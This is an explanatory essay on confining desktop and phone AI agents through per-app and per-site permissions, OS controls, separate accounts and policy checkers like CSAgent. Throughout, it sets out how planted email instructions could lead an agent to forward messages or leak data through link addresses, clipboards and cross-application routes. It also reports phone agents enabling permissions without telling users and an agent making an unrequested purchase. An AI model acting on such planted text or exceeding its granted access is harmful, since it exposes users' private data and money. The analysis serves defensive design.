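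Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all limit their desktop agents by application or website. One advantage is that software can enforce this limit without understanding the task. The operating system tracks which program owns each window, so a checker can keep the agent out of the banking application even if it can't determine whether a button saves or deletes.

### How the products do it

According to Anthropic's *Desktop application*, the documentation for the desktop version of Claude Code, the process worked like this in September 2026:

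1. The user turns on computer use, which is off by default, and on a Mac also grants the two system permissions that it needs.
2. The first time Claude needs an application, a prompt names it and shows how much control Claude will get. The user chooses "Allow for this session" or "Deny".
3. While Claude works, Claude Code hides the user's other windows.
4. The approval expires at the end of the session. In sessions started through Dispatch, a feature for sending Claude tasks from a phone, it expires after 30 minutes and Claude has to ask again.

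The amount of control depends on the type of application:

| Level | What Claude can do | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| View only | Look at the application without operating it | Web browsers and trading applications |
| Click only | Operate it with the mouse, but not the keyboard | Terminals and code editors |
| Full control | Operate it with both mouse and keyboard | Everything else |

A checker can know only the program and the kind of input for certain, and these levels make good use of both. An agent that can't type will have trouble entering a command in a terminal, but it can still click a Run button in a code editor, and it may have written the code itself with its other tools. That may be why Claude Code warns users that approving a terminal or code editor is "equivalent to shell access". Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, the guide to the same feature in Claude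 Code's command-line version, also warns that Finder, the Mac's file manager, can read or write any file and that System Settings can change system settings. The user may still approve all of these programs.

Users can't change the levels, so someone who only wants a summary of the week's mail can't set the mail application to view only. The agent gets full control of it because the application falls under "everything else", the same category as the calculator.

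In the command-line version, the prompt also shows how many other applications Claude Code will hide and whether Claude is requesting extra permissions, such as clipboard access. The prompt appears in the user's terminal window, which Claude Code leaves out of its screenshots so that prompts in the session can't feed back into the model.

Anthropic's pages differ on trading applications. According to the Claude Code documentation, they were view only, both on the desktop as of September and on the command line as of October. According to the Cowork help page, as of November, Anthropic blocks investment, trading and cryptocurrency applications by default. A view-only application still shows the model the user's holdings, while a blocked one does not. The Cowork page also covers Claude Code, so Anthropic may have changed the rule since October, or one of the pages may be out of date. Cowork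 users can also add applications to a blocklist, and the software then refuses any request to use them.

Codex asks before it uses an application, but users can choose "Always allow" to let it use that application in future tasks without asking. They can remove applications from the always-allowed list in the settings. The macOS permissions are separate from this list, so Codex's own software has to restrict the agent to the approved applications.

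Google added computer use to its Gemini application for the Mac on November 19, 2026. *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026) presents it as a way to automate repetitive tasks across applications and websites. *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* (Cross, 2026) reports that users select which applications Gemini may access, can watch it work in a live preview, and get confirmation prompts before sensitive operations. Gemini also has an "Always allow" option that carries over to later tasks. This account of Google's controls is second-hand, so its details warrant some caution.

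Standing approvals accumulate across jobs. If a person gives an agent five jobs in a month, each in a different application, and picks "Always allow" every time, the agent starts the sixth job with access to all five applications. If that job only needs the mail application, the agent has access to four others that nobody decided it needed. Approvals that last for one session mostly avoid this, although a milder form of the problem can occur within a long session. If Claude fetches the invoice from the mail application and then posts a note in the company chat, it still has access to the mail application while posting.

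### The invoice task with only the mail application

Now suppose that the user is careful, and approves the mail application and nothing else. Here are the powers from the person's account that the invoice task doesn't need:

| Unneeded power | Does the agent still have it? |
|---|---|
| Post in the company chat | No |
| Change passwords or install software through the system settings | No |
| Use the browser with the person's logins | Not directly, but a link in a message may open a page |
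| Read or overwrite the person's other files | In part, through the dialogs for saving and attaching files |
| Read other messages | Yes |
| Send, forward and delete messages | Yes |
| Set up automatic forwarding | Yes |

Limiting an agent to one application can remove most of the excess controls by count. The constructed mail application has 96 controls, and the task needs five of them. If four other applications of the same size are available, the agent starts with 480 controls, of which 475 are excess. Approving only the mail application removes 384 of the excess controls, or about 81%. The remaining 91 are in the mail application, and they include the control that forwards every incoming message to a stranger.

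The mail application is especially risky to allow because it holds private messages, displays text from anyone who knows the address, and can send data out. An attacker who misled the agent would hardly need a second program to steal information. The risk extends to other files, because the agent could use the attachment dialog to send last year's tax return without opening the file manager.

A mailbox also gives some access to the person's other accounts, because many services email password-reset links and multi-factor authentication codes, the short codes that confirm a login. Cross reports that Google warns in its documentation that Gemini can read such codes. An agent confined to the mail application couldn't log in to the person's bank, but it could forward a code to someone who was trying to.

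OpenWork's developers acknowledge that their desktop agent, once given access to an application, can still make meaningful changes within it, such as saving files or sending messages. They advise users to describe the intended task clearly, which may reduce misunderstandings but does not restrict what the agent can do.

Approving a whole application can grant more access than an agent needs. The invoice task doesn't strictly require the file manager, but a careful agent might check the Invoices folder afterwards to confirm that the file is there. If it does this on the screen, the user has to approve Finder, and so accept the warning about reading or writing any file, just to let the agent look in one folder.

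The extra warnings are a good idea because they describe what access to an application allows. Most people know what System Settings is, but fewer will have thought about what a program could do with it. Anthropic's documented warnings don't cover mail applications, but one such as "Can send messages as you" would be easy to add. It wouldn't narrow the permission, but people would know what they were granting.

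### Where the boundary leaks

Approving only the mail application doesn't fully keep the agent out of other programs, since a link in a message may open in Chrome without the user's approval. According to Anthropic, the page still loads in that case, although Chrome's window stays hidden from Claude.

If the agent clicked the link by mistake, the result is usually a stray tab, but some links confirm an email address or unsubscribe the reader as soon as the page loads. A web address can also carry information to the site's owner. An agent that can write a link in a draft and then click it could put private text into the address, much as the attack on Claude Code put secret keys into the name that it gave to `ping`. This would work even if the agent couldn't see Chrome.

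Blocking an application by name has a similar limit. Anthropic says Claude can't interact directly with an application on the user's denied list, but may still affect it through an allowed one. For example, accepting an invitation in an allowed mail application may add an event to a denied calendar application, and an agent with access to Finder could move a denied application's documents to the Trash.

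The clipboard also connects applications. If the user has just copied an account number from a banking application, an agent that can paste into a mail message can disclose it without entering the banking application. OpenAI says that Codex can interact with the clipboard in the target application. The command-line version of Claude Code lists clipboard access separately in its approval prompt, which is better, but a user who approves it still can't specify which copied text the agent may use.

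All of these leaks occur because application scope controls where the agent's inputs go, but the effects of those inputs can occur anywhere the approved application can reach. Complete mediation would also require a check when the mail application has the system open a link or when it changes the calendar. The agent's developer usually can't add those checks, because the requests come from the mail application.

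Approving more applications makes the problem grow faster than their number. Cross reports a warning from Google that malicious instructions in one application could lead Gemini to act in another that it can access. With two approved applications, *A* and *B*, text in *A* could cause an action in *B*, or the reverse. For *n* applications that the agent can both read and operate, the number of such routes is:

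*cross-application routes = n × (n − 1)*

Two applications have two routes between them, one in each direction, and five have twenty. Most of these would be harmless, or of no use to an attacker, but a user who answers five permission prompts is unlikely to think about the combinations. OpenAI's advice to give Codex one clear target application or flow at a time is therefore sound, at least for tasks that fit in one.

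### One browser, many applications

Permission by application works less well for browsers than for any other program. The operating system treats a recipe, a bank statement and a company's payroll as windows of the same application. If the user approves the browser so that the agent can read the recipe, a limit by application doesn't stop the agent from opening the other two.

Saved logins make this worse. OpenAI notes that Codex can interact with pages where the user is already signed in, and tells users to review actions on websites as if they were taking those actions themselves. This advice is reasonable for someone who is watching, but less useful to someone who delegated the job in order to do something else.

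Anthropic's Claude Code makes browsers view only, so Claude can't click or type in them through general screen control. It has to use a tool made for browsers instead, which has access to the page's address. View-only access doesn't protect the agent from instructions planted in a page, because the model can still read them and act on them in another application.

One of those tools is a browser built into Claude Code, which Anthropic keeps separate from the user's own browser, with none of its saved logins or history. For the invoice task, the user could sign in only to a web mailbox there. The agent could still visit the bank's website, but it would not be logged in to the user's account. This removes much of the access the agent doesn't need without anyone writing a rule about banks. When users want Claude to work in their existing logged-in sessions, Anthropic directs them to the Claude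 in Chrome extension, which shares the browser's logins and so depends more on rules about individual sites.

### Permission by website

In Claude in Chrome's manual mode, Claude must ask before visiting any website that isn't in the plan the user approved. During the task, the user can allow a single action on a site or choose "Always allow actions on this site". Anthropic warns that with the second option Claude may take unintended actions across the website. On certain websites, Claude needs approval for every action. Users can review and revoke site permissions in settings, and companies can set allowlists and blocklists for their staff.

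Permission by website helps most when the task changes direction. Say the March message in a web mailbox contains only a link to the supplier's billing site. That site isn't in the plan, so Claude has to ask. The user gets a specific question about a site they can recognise, just when the job turns out to differ from the one they described. But approving the site would also let Claude accept its new terms of service, which wouldn't appear in the question.

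Permission by website also depends on what counts as one site. The browser built into Claude Code requires separate approval for each subdomain, so permission for `mail.example.com` doesn't extend to `payroll.example.com`. This is useful if a company puts its email and payroll on separate subdomains. If it puts them at `example.com/mail` and `example.com/payroll` instead, one approval would presumably cover both. The company's web developers probably chose between these arrangements for reasons unrelated to agents.

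Claude Code normally checks a new site against a list of allowed domains before Claude goes there, but it skips this check in Auto mode and in the mode that bypasses permissions. Safety classifiers still review clicks and typing on outside websites in every mode. They look for actions that seem unsafe, so they can't replace a list of the sites the task needs.

### Readable and writable sites

An agent can have permission to read a site without having permission to act on it. Google built this distinction into Agent Origin Sets, a design it announced in December 2025 for Gemini in Chrome. According to Android Central's *Google's new model stops Gemini from going rogue in Chrome*, Google's new security measures in the browser respond mainly to the risk of prompt injection.

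An origin is roughly a website as the browser's security rules define it, identified by its protocol, host name and port, as in `https://mail.example.com`. Browsers use origins to stop one site's code from reading another site's data. An agent, like a person, can get round that separation by reading one page and typing what it read into another.

Google's design keeps two sets of origins for each session. The agent may read content from origins in the read-only set, and may read, click and type on origins in the read-writable set. Before the agent can add an origin to either set, a separate check must confirm that the origin is relevant to the task. This check doesn't receive the content of untrusted pages, so text on a page can't influence it directly. The browser can withhold all other content from the model, including content from an outside origin embedded in a permitted page, such as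 an advertisement.

Suppose the user wants to compare the March invoice with the supplier's public price list and a competitor's. The agent has to click and type in the web mailbox but only has to read the price lists, so it gets write access to the mailbox, read-only access to the price lists, and no access to the bank. If the competitor's page contains an instruction to enter the invoice details in a form there, the browser can block the typing even if the model tries to follow the instruction.

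If the agent can read *r* sites and act on *w* of them, the number of ways to carry information from one site into a different one is:

*cross-site routes = w × (r − 1)*

If all three sites are writable, there are six routes. If only the mailbox is writable, there are two, both leading into the mailbox. This reduction doesn't require anyone to work out what each button does. The count assumes that reading a page sends no information out, but the browser has to request the page's address, and an address can carry information. A read-only limit therefore also needs some control over which addresses the agent can open.

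Claude Code similarly limits browsers on the desktop to view-only access, but Anthropic assigns that level by category. Google's design comes closer to least privilege because the same site can be read-only for a price comparison and writable for placing an order.

### What a single site still contains

The formula leaves out routes that begin and end on the same site, including the most worrying one in the invoice task. A planted message contains an instruction to forward fifty emails to a stranger. The agent reads the message, finds the emails and sends them, all within the mailbox, so it never visits another origin. The mail service then delivers the emails from its own servers, which the browser does not control.

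Permission by website can't separate content from controls within one origin, which is a problem in some form for every site that displays other people's writing. On GitLab, an outsider's comment and the controls for a private project may share an origin. If an agent's task is to post "we're done" on issue 745, permission by website could at best restrict the agent to writing on GitLab. The agent could still close the issue, comment on a different one or change a project's settings if the user's account allowed it.

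Making the mailbox read-only would prevent the forwarding, but it would also prevent the agent from searching, opening the invoice or clicking Save Attachment. Each of these requires clicking or typing, so the browser treats them as writing, even though they change little or nothing in the mailbox. The distinction between reading and acting is useful for setting different permissions on different sites, but it can't separate Save Attachment from Delete on a site where the agent has to click.

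### What the limit is worth

The main advantage of permission by application or website is that people can understand the permission request. They know what their mail application is and that the invoices are in it. They also get fewer requests. Fetching 40 invoices needs only one approval for the mail application, so the user has some chance of reading the request.

Permission by application also limits what the agent sees. With other windows hidden, a screenshot of the mailbox doesn't include the salary spreadsheet behind it. The agent is less likely to click in the wrong window, and text planted in an unrelated document can't mislead it. For ordinary mistakes, these benefits may matter more than the leaks, because an agent that ends up in Chrome by accident and can't see the window is unlikely to do much there.

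Permission by application or website works best for excluding those that the task plainly doesn't need. A user who wants an agent to fetch an invoice can exclude the bank, the company chat and the system settings without understanding the controls in any of them. This kind of permission also works well for programs that do very little. Approving a document viewer that can only open and print files lets the agent do roughly what a user would expect from the program's name.

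But the approval shows only that the task involves the mail application, not that it needs everything the application can do. Some agents confused the two in the study of Android permission dialogs, where they often let a calendar application read the user's contacts simply because the task was in the calendar. Permission by application builds the same mistake into the product. For an application as broad as mail, it does little to limit the agent to what the task needs, though a user who has approved one careful prompt might reasonably think it does more.

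## Can the operating system or a separate account set the limit instead?

An application usually relies on other software to carry out what someone clicks. The operating system saves its files and a mail server sends its messages, and either can reject a request. If an account doesn't have permission to write to a folder, saving there will fail whether the user clicks the Save button, presses its keyboard shortcut or types a command in a terminal.

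A limit at this level avoids much of the difficulty of checking clicks. The request specifies an operation and an object, such as creating march.pdf in Invoices, so nobody has to predict what a click at (1106, 640) will do. Administrators also don't have to find every control that has a given effect. A limit on deleting messages works even if they overlook a key that deletes them, because the button, the menu entry and the key all send the same request to the server.

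The limit can come from the operating system's permissions, a separate place for the agent to work, or a restricted account with the online service.

### Permissions on a Mac

Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* explains that macOS has enforced user consent for file access since version 10.15. Permission to control other applications has been much less specific. Standard buttons in any application respond to assistive software automatically, so one Accessibility permission covers nearly every application. In macOS 27.2, Apple combined this power with others in a setting called "Device Control and Data Access". Apple's description of the setting, quoted in Hackett's *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (2026), included sending email, monitoring the keyboard, recording the screen and controlling any app.

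Full Disk Access is a separate macOS permission for files that the system otherwise protects, including stored emails and messages. An agent that has it may be able to read a mailbox without opening the mail application.

On October 2, 2026, Apple announced that it would make Full Disk Access harder to grant. According to Pogorelec's *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (2026), Apple said the permission largely bypasses its privacy controls so that backup apps can work. Apple warned that some developers' use of the permission could expose users' files, correspondence and browsing records without those users fully understanding what they had granted, and that more capable and autonomous AI agents would increase the risk. The permission also reduces the privacy of the people a user corresponds with, who never see the prompt.

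In *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls on Mac Developers*, Voorhees (2026) agreed about agents but called the part about backup apps "nonsense". The apps with Full Disk Access on Voorhees's MacBook Pro included launchers, Apple's image editor Pixelmator Pro and a football game. Apple therefore can't limit the permission to backup software without breaking apps that people rely on.

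The new controls appeared on November 16 in the second test version of macOS 27.3. Apple split Device Control and Data Access into "Accessibility" and "System & App Protection Override", and revised Full Disk Access at the same time:

| Setting | Meant for | How an app gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Assistive technology | Developers can request an entitlement from Apple to keep the earlier, simpler process |
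| System & App Protection Override | Apps that control other apps or automate tasks | The user picks which apps it may control, or overrides the protections for the whole Mac |
| Full Disk Access | Backup and security software | The user picks folders, or confirms each type of data separately and then gives access to everything |

Apple therefore separated the two settings by purpose. A user can now let an automation tool control Mail but not Messages. Codex and Claude Code already request approval for each application, but in macOS 27.3 the operating system can enforce the limit, so a fault in the agent's software should not remove it. Users can also require an app to request permission every time, and an indicator appears when one app controls another. Pogorelec notes that the changes apply only to new requests, so an agent that already had broad access keeps it.

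Jang and colleagues recommended in 2014 that reading be separated from controlling, but Apple did not do this. The Mac developer Michael Tsai expected to find that separation and could not. He notes in *System & App Protection Override* (2026) that the Accessibility pane still describes apps as able to "control apps as if they were you". Full Disk Access has no read-only option either. Tsai argues in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (2026) that it should have one, because people would be more comfortable sharing data with an app that could not damage it.

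A bigger problem for GUI agents is that the operating system generally checks the permissions of the application the agent is using, not the agent's own. When an agent clicks Save in the mail application, for example, the mail application writes the file. Even if a user denies the agent access to every protected folder, it might still attach last year's tax return to an email. Tsai similarly observes that an app without Full Disk Access can get some of the same data by controlling other apps. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, with the mail application in the compiler's role. A folder limit holds for everything the agent clicks only if it also applies to the applications the agent operates.

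Some users think Apple has already gone too far. Tsai quotes Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, who complained that people had asked for fewer alerts so that agents could work without constant supervision, and Apple had responded with new ones. Steinberger had a Mac with no data to protect, but he could not leave an agent alone on it to build iPhone apps. His complaint seems fair, because Apple shows the same warnings on an empty computer, where the permission is nearly harmless, as on a family computer, where it is dangerous.

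In the November version, apps also had no way to tell macOS which folders they needed, so developers had to write instructions for users to follow in the settings. Apple seems to have addressed this since. Pandey (2026) reported on December 4, in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, that a new feature called Private Folders lets apps request specific sensitive folders instead of Full Disk Access.

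### Google's rule for Android

Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API*, a policy for its Play store, prohibits Android apps from using the accessibility service to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". For a narrow, clear purpose, an app may still follow a fixed script that a person wrote, such as "If Trigger X occurs, perform Action Y". Verified tools for people with disabilities may act autonomously when that serves their core purpose. A general voice assistant doesn't qualify, even if it helps some people who have difficulty using their hands.

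Google (2025) described this wording as a clarification of existing rules, effective January 28, 2026. Its reasons were that autonomous use can change settings without permission, bypass Android's privacy controls, and carry out actions without the user's knowledge or consent.

Treating scripts and agents differently is sensible, since a reviewer can read a script in advance. But the rule is a condition for listing an app in a store and does not narrow the permission. An app with the permission can reach the same controls whether the taps come from a script or a model, so enforcement depends on Google detecting which one the app uses.

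The rule also has little effect where phones don't use Google's store, as in China, which blocks Google. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes a study by the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute of six smartphones with AI agents. The agents enabled accessibility permissions without notifying users, and could then see bank card passwords and chat logs and operate the screen. Some phones turned the permission off after each task, but others left it on after using it to hail a ride.

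### A separate place to work

The user can give an agent a separate desktop instead of narrowing its permissions on their own. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, with its own files and applications. A container is a lighter alternative that isolates a group of programs but shares the core of the host's operating system. Anthropic's sample set-up for developers is a container with its own display, a browser and an office suite. The agent can click on anything there, but the user's other windows are not on the screen. Anthropic also advises developers to keep login details away from the model and to limit internet access to an allowlist of domains.

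An agent in an empty virtual machine can do little harm, but it can't fetch the invoice until somebody signs in to the mailbox. Somebody also has to arrange a way to copy the file out of the virtual machine.

Microsoft has been testing an option that separates agents from the user less than a virtual machine does. Its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025, last updated in December) describes an "agent workspace" in which each agent has its own Windows account and works in its own session alongside the user's. Microsoft considers this more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations. The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so turns it on for everyone who uses the computer.

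Copilot Actions, a Microsoft agent that clicks, types and scrolls, runs under its own account, separate from the user's. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), this distinguishes the agent's work from the user's. It also lets Windows check the agent's permissions separately, so the agent does not inherit all of the user's permissions by default.

However, an agent in the workspace can still use any application installed for all users and open any folder that every account on the computer can open. If the user consents, it also gets read and write access to Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In newer preview versions, the user can choose "Allow Always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent, but the choice covers all six folders together, so letting an agent save an invoice in Documents also lets it overwrite photographs in Pictures.

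The same Microsoft page includes the principle that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound", but access to six whole folders does not meet that standard. Microsoft calls the feature experimental and promises more granular controls before general release. Until then, a user could refuse access to the six folders and collect the invoice from a folder that both accounts can use. An agent can also be given its own rented computer. Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) promotes Cloud PCs, which are Windows computers that customers use over the internet, for agents as well as people.

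A separate browser profile is the easiest of these arrangements to set up. Like the browser built into Claude Code, it starts without the user's saved logins or history. But the browser still runs in the user's operating-system account, so its upload dialog can open the user's files.

| Place to work | What it keeps from the agent | What can follow the agent in |
|---|---|---|
| Separate browser profile | The user's other logins, saved passwords and history | Sites the user signs in to there; the user's files, through upload and download dialogs |
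| Agent workspace in Windows | The user's desktop and most of the user's profile folder | Six personal folders if the user consents; applications and folders open to every account |
| Virtual machine or container | The main computer's files, applications and sessions | Any folder or clipboard shared with the main computer; any account the user signs in to there |

Whichever arrangement the user picks, the task needs some signed-in account. If the agent signs in to the mailbox as the user, the mail server lets it do everything the user can. The planted request to send fifty emails works just as well in a virtual machine, and deleting the machine afterwards doesn't recall the emails.

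### An account that cannot send

The mail server can set a limit here because it has to distinguish sending a message from searching a web mailbox in order to carry out either request. To the operating system, both look like a browser exchanging data with the same website.

Suppose the mail system at the user's company lets an administrator give one account permission to read another person's mailbox but not to send from it. The administrator creates an account for the agent and gives it this access to the user's mailbox. The user then asks for the March invoice as before, and the agent signs in with its own account in a separate browser profile.

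| Action | Agent signed in as the user | Agent signed in with read-only access |
|---|---|---|
| Find the invoice and download the attachment | Works | Works |
| Read other messages | Works | Works, unless the administrator shares only one folder |
| Send or forward from the user's address | Works | The server refuses |
| Delete messages | Works | The server refuses |
| Set up automatic forwarding | Works | The server refuses |
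| Open a link with private text in its address | Works | Works |
| Save over last year's invoice | Works | Works |

The page may still display a Forward button, and the agent may click it, but the server will reject the request if it checks the account's rights when the request arrives. The agent could bypass the limit if the company had only greyed out the button, as in the business applications that Mulliner and colleagues examined.

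The administrator could easily overlook that the agent's new account probably has its own mailbox and may be able to send from it. If so, a misled agent could copy the fifty emails into a new message and send them from its own address. The administrator has to remove the right to send from this mailbox as well, or at least restrict it to recipients inside the company.

Narrowing what the agent can read takes more work. If the mailbox holds 20,000 messages and the agent needs one, read-only access still exposes the other 19,999. The user could have a mail rule copy messages from known suppliers into a folder and share only that folder. If the folder holds 60 messages, the agent can read only 59 it doesn't need, and a stranger's planted message would normally not be among them. But the rule would also miss an invoice from a new supplier, or from a known supplier with a new address, and the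 agent would report that the invoice doesn't exist.

The last two rows of the table need limits elsewhere. An allowlist of domains would stop most links from carrying text to strangers, and file permissions can protect last year's invoice. With all of these in place, the agent would have little more access than the task requires. Setting them up may not be worth the trouble for one invoice, but it might be for forty a month.

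For purchases, the equivalent limit is a spending cap. If Operator had been using a card with a $20 limit, the $31 purchase of eggs would have failed, whichever page it used to order them. A $50 limit would have let it through. The cap takes no account of whether the user asked for the eggs, but it does put a ceiling on the loss:

*total spent ≤ cap*

A spending cap on the agent's card limits the total loss from mistaken orders, however many the agent places, provided the card issuer applies the cap to the total and the agent has no other way to pay.

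### When there is no smaller account

Many consumer services have only one kind of login, which lets the agent do anything the customer can. A person with a free mailbox often has no administrator who could restrict the agent and no read-only role to give it. They could instead open a second mailbox for the agent and have suppliers' messages forwarded there automatically. The agent could still send mail, but not from the user's address, and it would have only invoices to leak.

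That works for invoices because the agent needs only copies of them. Other tasks need the user's real identity. An agent filling in a passport application can't use a stranger's details, and an agent reordering printer paper on a company's existing contract may need an account that can place orders. In these cases, a separate account with enough access to do the task can also do the damage it was meant to prevent.

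Roles also tend to last longer than tasks. The delegated mailbox suits fetching invoices, but if the user next asks the agent to reply to the supplier, somebody has to give the account the right to send. People in a hurry may well never remove that right, as happens with "Always allow".

### When the service objects

A limit set by the service requires the service's cooperation, and the launch of an AI phone in China showed what can happen without it. On December 1, 2025, ZTE released the Nubia M153, a phone with a built-in assistant called Doubao from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Users could ask Doubao aloud to place orders, manage bookings and reply to messages across several apps.

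*WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) reported that ByteDance's assistant used an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which phone makers typically reserve for their own system components. The assistant could read the screen and simulate touches in other apps. One expert said that ZTE's phone treated it as part of the operating system rather than as third-party software. The agent's access to other apps therefore came from the operating system.

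Within days, users who ran WeChat through the assistant were logged out, with an error message about an abnormal login environment. In their apps, Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told users to disable the assistant before continuing. WeChat denied taking deliberate action and suggested that its existing security controls had reacted. ByteDance replied that the assistant used the permission only with the user's explicit consent and would not make payments or verify the user's identity.

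The banks blocked the phone even though the user had consented. According to Sacks, they could not distinguish the agent's actions from the customer's, which made fraud harder to detect. The shopping site Taobao and the payment service Alipay also blocked the phone.

Companies also had money at stake, since an assistant that orders food or taxis for people decides which apps get their business. Defenders of the phone dismissed the security concerns as commercial rivalry. There was some history of this, as Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) reports that Tencent, which owns WeChat, blocked links from ByteDance's office software in 2020. But security and rivalry could both have been motives, and the banks' difficulty would be real even if no company had anything to gain.

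Tech Edition's *ByteDance faces growing resistance as Chinese apps block its AI-driven smartphone* (2025) reported that ByteDance had confirmed scaling back the assistant's capabilities. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) lists finance, rewards and gaming as the restricted areas.

On the day of the launch, a Chinese standards committee had published guidelines that forbid agents to bypass an app's verification by imitating the user. Li and colleagues report that the committee favours dual authorization but admits that a robust mechanism will take time to build. Presumably both the user and the app would have to agree to the agent's access. An app that could recognise an agent might let it check a delivery but not spend money. WeChat's controls seem to have had no such intermediate setting, so they logged the user out.

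## Can rules be attached to individual controls, or to a plan fixed in advance?

If a mail service offers no restricted account, the user has to approve the whole mail application, which gives the agent access to Delete as well as Save Attachment. Researchers have tried two ways to limit what an agent can do within an application. One attaches conditions to each control, so that a button works only when the task requires it. The other has a model write the agent's plan before anything on the screen can influence the plan, then prevents the agent from departing from it.

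### Conditions on each control

CSAgent, the access-control system that Gong and colleagues published in September 2025 and have since revised, attaches conditions to controls. It works from an application's source code. For an Android app, the preparation goes like this:

1. A language model reads the source files and picks out the event handlers, which are the pieces of code that run when someone taps a control. Developers name these in many different ways, so a plain text search would miss some. The model also notes which control triggers each handler.
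2. A conventional analysis tool traces which functions each handler calls, which functions those call, and so on. The result is a call graph, and it might reveal that a button labelled Done ends up sending a message.
3. The model rates each function as normal, conditional or dangerous. Normal functions always run, and dangerous ones, such as resetting the system, need the user's confirmation. For a conditional function, the model predicts the intents behind it, meaning the reasons people might have for using it.
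4. For each intent, the model writes the conditions that must hold before the function may run.

The developer would ship the resulting file with the app. Once per user request, while the agent is starting work, a second model picks the matching intents from the file and extracts details such as a recipient's name. Each time the agent taps the screen, CSAgent finds the element at those coordinates, looks up its function and tests the conditions with ordinary code. This narrows the action-effect gap because the source code describes what the tap does, which the coordinates don't show.

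A policy in CSAgent has this structure:

*application → function → intent → rules*

Each rule consists of a context (some fact about the request, the device or the agent's actions), a constraint on that fact, and guidance for the agent if the constraint fails. The function may run only if every rule for the current intent holds. Here is a constructed policy for the button that confirms a save in the mail application, under the intent "save an attachment":

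| Context | Where the value comes from | Constraint | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination folder | The proposed action | Same as the folder in the user's request | Save in the folder the user named |
| Existing file with this name | The operating system | None | Choose a different name |
| Source message | The agent's earlier actions | One that the search returned | Go back to the search results |

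For the invoice task, the second model would extract "Invoices" as the folder. When the agent clicks at (880, 702), CSAgent finds the confirm button there and checks the three rules. If last year's invoice has the same file name, the second rule fails and the agent has to pick another name. If the user has widened the window and the click lands on Delete instead, CSAgent looks up the policy for Delete and blocks the click, because none of that policy's intents match a request to save an invoice. It would block an attempt to create a forwarding rule for the same reason.

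The policy would still let the agent save the wrong year's invoice, since the search returned that one too. To prevent this, someone would have had to think of adding a rule about the date.

### How well CSAgent did

Gong and colleagues tested CSAgent with three kinds of agent. They compared it with a checker that had a model write and apply rules afresh before every action:

| Benchmark | The agent works through | Attacks that succeeded: CSAgent | Attacks that succeeded: fresh rules | CSAgent policies per application |
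|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | A phone's screen | 1.21% | 5.09% | 150.4 |
| AgentBench | A command line | 0.11% | 1.00% | 120 |
| AgentDojo | API tools | 1.97% | 4.82% | 13.25 |

Without protection, 47.18% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. The other two benchmarks have no such baseline because their tests didn't involve an attacker trying to mislead an agent. Instead, the researchers paired a user's request with an action that didn't fit it and counted how often the checker let the action through.

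The 1.21% therefore measures how well the rules catch mismatches. A mismatch can be obvious, such as deleting a contact when the user asked for an alarm, or subtle, such as forwarding the right message to the wrong address. Attackers would presumably aim for subtle mismatches, so the rate against attackers could be much higher.

AgentDojo uses planted instructions. CSAgent blocked all of them in three of AgentDojo's four settings, which were banking, the workplace chat service Slack, and office work. In the fourth, travel, 7.86% succeeded. Gong and colleagues attribute these to unsafe content, which CSAgent isn't meant to catch.

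Under attack, agents with CSAgent finished 35.48% of the AgentDojo tasks that users had set them, compared with 53.75% for unprotected agents. In the Slack setting, the rate fell from 64.76% to 18.10% with CSAgent. The researchers had set CSAgent to trust local sources, such as files and the calendar, but not email or the web. When an action depended on an untrusted source, CSAgent stopped it to ask the user, and each stop counted as a failure. A real user could have approved the action, but the invoice task depends on an email from start to finish, so that user might have to answer many questions.

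Across the three benchmarks, CSAgent reduced the agents' task completion by an average of 9.33%, although the paper's abstract gives 5.42%. The loss was under 5% on AndroidWorld and AgentBench. That is a modest sacrifice if the protection is as good as the tests suggest.

The number of policies may matter more than either rate. A graphical app in AndroidWorld needed about eleven times as many policies as a set of tools in AgentDojo, even though CSAgent writes them only for functions that affect security. The model can leave something out of each one. Gong and colleagues found that incomplete policies caused the remaining failures on AndroidWorld and AgentBench. After one round of revision, CSAgent blocked every attack in those tests. But revising policies after a failed test will naturally fix that failure, so the perfect score is weak evidence that no other gaps remain.

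Gong and colleagues also offer a proof that CSAgent never executes an unsafe action. They treat a conditional action as safe when it satisfies its policy, and assume that every sensitive function has a policy containing all the necessary conditions. The proof therefore shows that CSAgent enforces its rules, but not that the rules are right. The missing rule about the invoice's date wouldn't contradict the proof. They accept this limit, and compare writing complete policies to writing software without bugs.

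The need for source code is a bigger practical obstacle. The GUI tests used open-source apps and Android's own system apps, but a user who wants to restrict a commercial mail application usually can't get its code. The alternatives seem worse for now. CSAgent found nearly twice as many controls and handlers as a tool that explores apps by operating them, and about four times as many as one that analyses apps without a language model. CSAgent deliberately skipped some of the controls it missed, such as buttons that only open a menu.

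The lookup can also fail, because a click identifies a function only if the system can find a control at that point. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not always find one for recorded taps. A keyboard shortcut has no coordinates, so a desktop version would need another way to connect shortcuts to functions.

### Rules written for one request

CSAgent has to predict why people might use each function before any request arrives. A checker could instead generate rules after receiving a request, for that request alone.

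*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, a system that sets a policy for each request before the agent acts. A model writes the policy from the request, the documentation for the agent's tools, and context that the developer considers safe, such as the user's list of email addresses. It gives a reason for each rule, and ordinary code then checks every action against the policy. The model never sees the contents of emails or files, so text planted there can't change the policy.

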